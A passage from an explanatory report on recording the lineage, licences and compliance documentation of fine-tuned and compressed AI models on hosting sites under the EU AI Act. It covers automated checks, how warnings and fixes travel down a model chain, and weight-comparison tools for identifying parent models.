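Some evidence supports treating warnings this way. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites research finding that prompts designed to make a particular model misbehave work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed for unrelated models do. It also argues that checking licence compliance means tracing all of a model's descendants, not just its children. A ban on commercial use in A's licence should therefore appear on C's page even if B's page omits it.

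B's record should link to A's entries instead of copying them. A copy would keep A's mistakes after A corrected them, and readers might take A's statements for B's.

### Automated checks

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues propose that hosting sites check repositories automatically, much as GitHub warns programmers about insecure components. The site would assess whether a model needs AI Act documentation, look for it and ask the owner to add anything missing. A language model could help draft the text, but this is risky unless the draft uses only facts the owner has supplied, because language models can easily generate a plausible account of training data without any information about it.

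Some checks only need arithmetic. If A's record lists its 15 trillion training tokens and B enters 1 billion, the site can show B that it is far below the Commission's one-third threshold. Having A's figure on record would also spare some modifiers from the lower threshold that applies when they cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute. The site could also add up the compute along a chain of models and flag when several small changes together take a model past 10^25 FLOP.

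The legal questions are harder for a site to automate. Whether a model is general-purpose depends partly on how many tasks it does well, and whether C acts commercially depends on facts not recorded on the site. A check that wrongly flagged 1% of Hugging Face's 3 million models would send about 30,000 false warnings. The site should therefore word the result as a question to the owner, such as "Did you release this model before August 2025?"

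D could run its own checks on the site's record. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, wrote 43 tests that a company's software can run before and after it releases an AI system. One test fails if the model provider's training summary is missing or not machine-readable. In trials on two companies' systems, an advisory chatbot and a content generator, the tests found everything a manual expert audit had found and cut the work by about 75%.

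Two systems are a small sample, and passing the tests does not prove compliance. A test can confirm that A's summary exists, but not that A listed all its sources. The tests can also be stricter than the law, because the Act does not require a machine-readable summary. Paul and Nandy make their chosen thresholds visible so that others can dispute them. Somebody must keep such tests up to date. Their paper gives August 2026 as the start of the high-risk rules, which the Omnibus has since postponed.

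### How updates would travel

Once the records are linked, the site can pass A's news down the chain.

| What A does | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects its training summary | B's page shows the correction, and B checks its own description | C's page shows the correction | D updates its technical file if the correction matters |
| Withdraws a version | B's page shows that the parent is withdrawn, and B decides whether to rebuild | C's page shows the same | D decides whether its copy is still safe to use |
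| Reports a flaw | B's page shows a warning until B tests its version | C's page shows a warning until somebody tests the file | D tests its tool and warns E if necessary |

Hugging Face already has part of this system. According to its *Hub documentation*, the owner of an older model can label it with the name of its replacement, and a banner with a link then appears on that model's page. This helps people who visit A's page, but D downloaded C's file, so the warning needs to appear on C's page too.

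A fix would take longer to reach D than a warning. If A corrects its weights, B has to repeat its fine-tuning on the new version before C can compress the result. If B takes three weeks and C takes two, D gets a corrected file five weeks after A's fix. If either B or C has lost interest, D never gets one. D could take over their work only if B had shared its data and C had shared its settings. Replacing the file might also require a new conformity assessment, unless D had planned for replacements.

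When A withdraws a version, the site should keep the record and the hash even if it deletes the weights. B's and C's versions and D's copy would still exist, and someone might need to identify the original years later. Ten years would be a sensible minimum, since that is the usual limit for product liability claims.

D will not see a warning unless it visits the page or the site can contact it. The site could let D subscribe to updates, but A should be wary of requiring an email address for the download, because A could lose the open-source exemption by doing so.

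Security flaws need a different order of notice, because a public warning on the day A discovers the flaw would also inform attackers while every older copy was still vulnerable. A could first tell the site, B and the known users in confidence, then publish the warning with a fix or after a set period. This is harder with volunteers like C, because the site would have to entrust the details to someone it cannot identify.

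Reports also need to go back up the supply chain. If D finds that the model treats foreign names unfairly, the site could forward the report to C, B and A without revealing their addresses. A could then warn companies that use other descendants of its model. Schnurr suggests a shared database of AI incidents, modelled on those in aviation and cybersecurity, which could also reach users of other hosting sites.

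### The record for the example chain

Suppose A is an EU company that released its language model under Apache 2.0 in March 2026, B filled in its page carefully, and C uploaded its file from an anonymous account without naming a parent model.

| Field | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Company, checked | Company, checked | Unknown |
| EU representative | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
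| Version and hash | March 2026 version, hash computed | First version, hash computed | Version unknown, hash computed |
| Parent | None | A's March 2026 version, with hash | Unknown |
| Method and compute | First training, 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP (declared) | Fine-tuning, 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP (declared) | 4-bit compression, read from the file |
| Data used in the change | Not applicable | 1 billion tokens, types of source declared | Calibration text unknown |
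| Licence | Apache 2.0, text present | Apache 2.0, text present | Apache 2.0 label, no text |
| Training summary | Present | Probably not required | Probably not required |
| Copyright policy | Declared | Probably not required | Probably not required |
| Tests and known failures | General scores, no test of names | General scores, no test of names | Unknown |
| Excluded uses and territories | None | None | Unknown |
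| Output marking | Not in the weights, left to D's software | Same as A | Same as A |
| Incident contact | Email address, tested | Email address, tested | None |

C's page does not name its parent model, so the site cannot link it to A's or B's page. D therefore does not find their documents, and a warning from A reaches B but goes no further. Comparing hashes does not reveal the parent, because compression changed the hash. Nobody can check C's licence label against the parent's licence, so the label is also doubtful.

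The site could look for a model's parent by comparing weights. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical 7-billion-parameter model, instead of the full 15 gigabytes, and takes about two minutes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. Erfan and colleagues counted about 1.15 million models created on Hugging Face in 2025. Five ordinary computers, taking two minutes per model, could sample them all within a year.

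The comparison would probably connect C's file to A's family but might not show whether C started from A's version or B's. When a model matches two close relatives almost equally well, the tool reports a tie. Bin Adil and Aamir designed it to avoid false accusations, so it describes weights as "statistically consistent with derivation" from another model rather than as copied. It cannot detect distillation, and a determined person could disguise a copy.

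To break the tie, the site could compress A's and B's versions with the most common settings and compare the hashes of the results with C's. An exact match would identify the parent without help from C, but a mismatch wouldn't rule out either version, because C might have used unusual settings.

C's name matters less than the missing record of the parent model. If C had named the exact version of B's model and listed the compression settings, D could have verified the compression without knowing who C was. B's identity matters more than C's because nobody can repeat the fine-tuning without B's data, so D has to rely on B's description.

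### Burden, secrecy and false authority

Filling in a long form would be a real burden on volunteers. If each of the 1.15 million models created in 2025 had taken its uploader five minutes, the total would have been about 95,000 hours, much of it spent on exercises and abandoned experiments. A site could ask for more only where more depends on the answer:

- **Every upload:** the site fills in the hash, date and file format, and the uploader gives the licence and parent or selects "unknown".
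- **Fine-tuned, merged or compressed models:** the uploader adds the method, data or settings, preferably through software that records them automatically.
- **General-purpose models from businesses:** the provider adds its identity, training summary, copyright declaration and contact.
- **Models that the site promotes or that many people download:** the owner adds test results and answers reports of faults.

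The last group would be fairly small, since only about 3% of the models Erfan and colleagues counted had more than 100 downloads. But downloads are an imperfect guide to importance. D might be the only company using C's file and still rank thousands of applicants with it, so even the least popular upload needs a record that lists its parent model and a hash.

A site could enforce these requirements by refusing uploads with incomplete records, but volunteers like C might then move to a site with no such requirements, and D would lose even the hash. Leaving models with incomplete records out of search results and recommendations seems better, because the files would stay available and C would have a reason to spend a minute naming B's model. For models whose developers exclude the EU, the site could also block downloads from there, although people can easily disguise their location.

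Trade secrets are a weaker objection, because the public record needs few of them. The site does not need A's technical file, which is for the AI Office, or D's confidential questions, which are for A. Holding them would also be dangerous, as the break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 suggests. A could instead publish a hash of its technical file. In a later dispute, it could then show the file to the AI Office and prove that it had not changed the file since publishing the hash. Details of B's training data are harder to protect, since D needs some of them to test for bias. B could publish the types of source and give the rest to D under a confidentiality agreement.

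The objection about false authority is harder to answer. A neat table on a well-known site makes an unchecked claim look official, and an uploader who must fill in every field may enter something meaningless just to finish. A score that only counted completed fields would reward this, so the site should show no overall score or compliance badge. Beside each entry, it should show whether the site measured the fact, found a document or only received a declaration, along with the date and the version it applies to.

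The site should also not penalise uploaders for admitting what they don't know. If answering "unknown" lowered C's model in the search results but guessing did not, C would guess. The site could accept "unknown" as a complete answer for facts C has no way of knowing, such as A's training data, but not for the parent model, which C knows. It should also let owners challenge anything it has inferred about their models, because a mistaken parent label could attribute the faults or licence restrictions of another developer's model to theirs.
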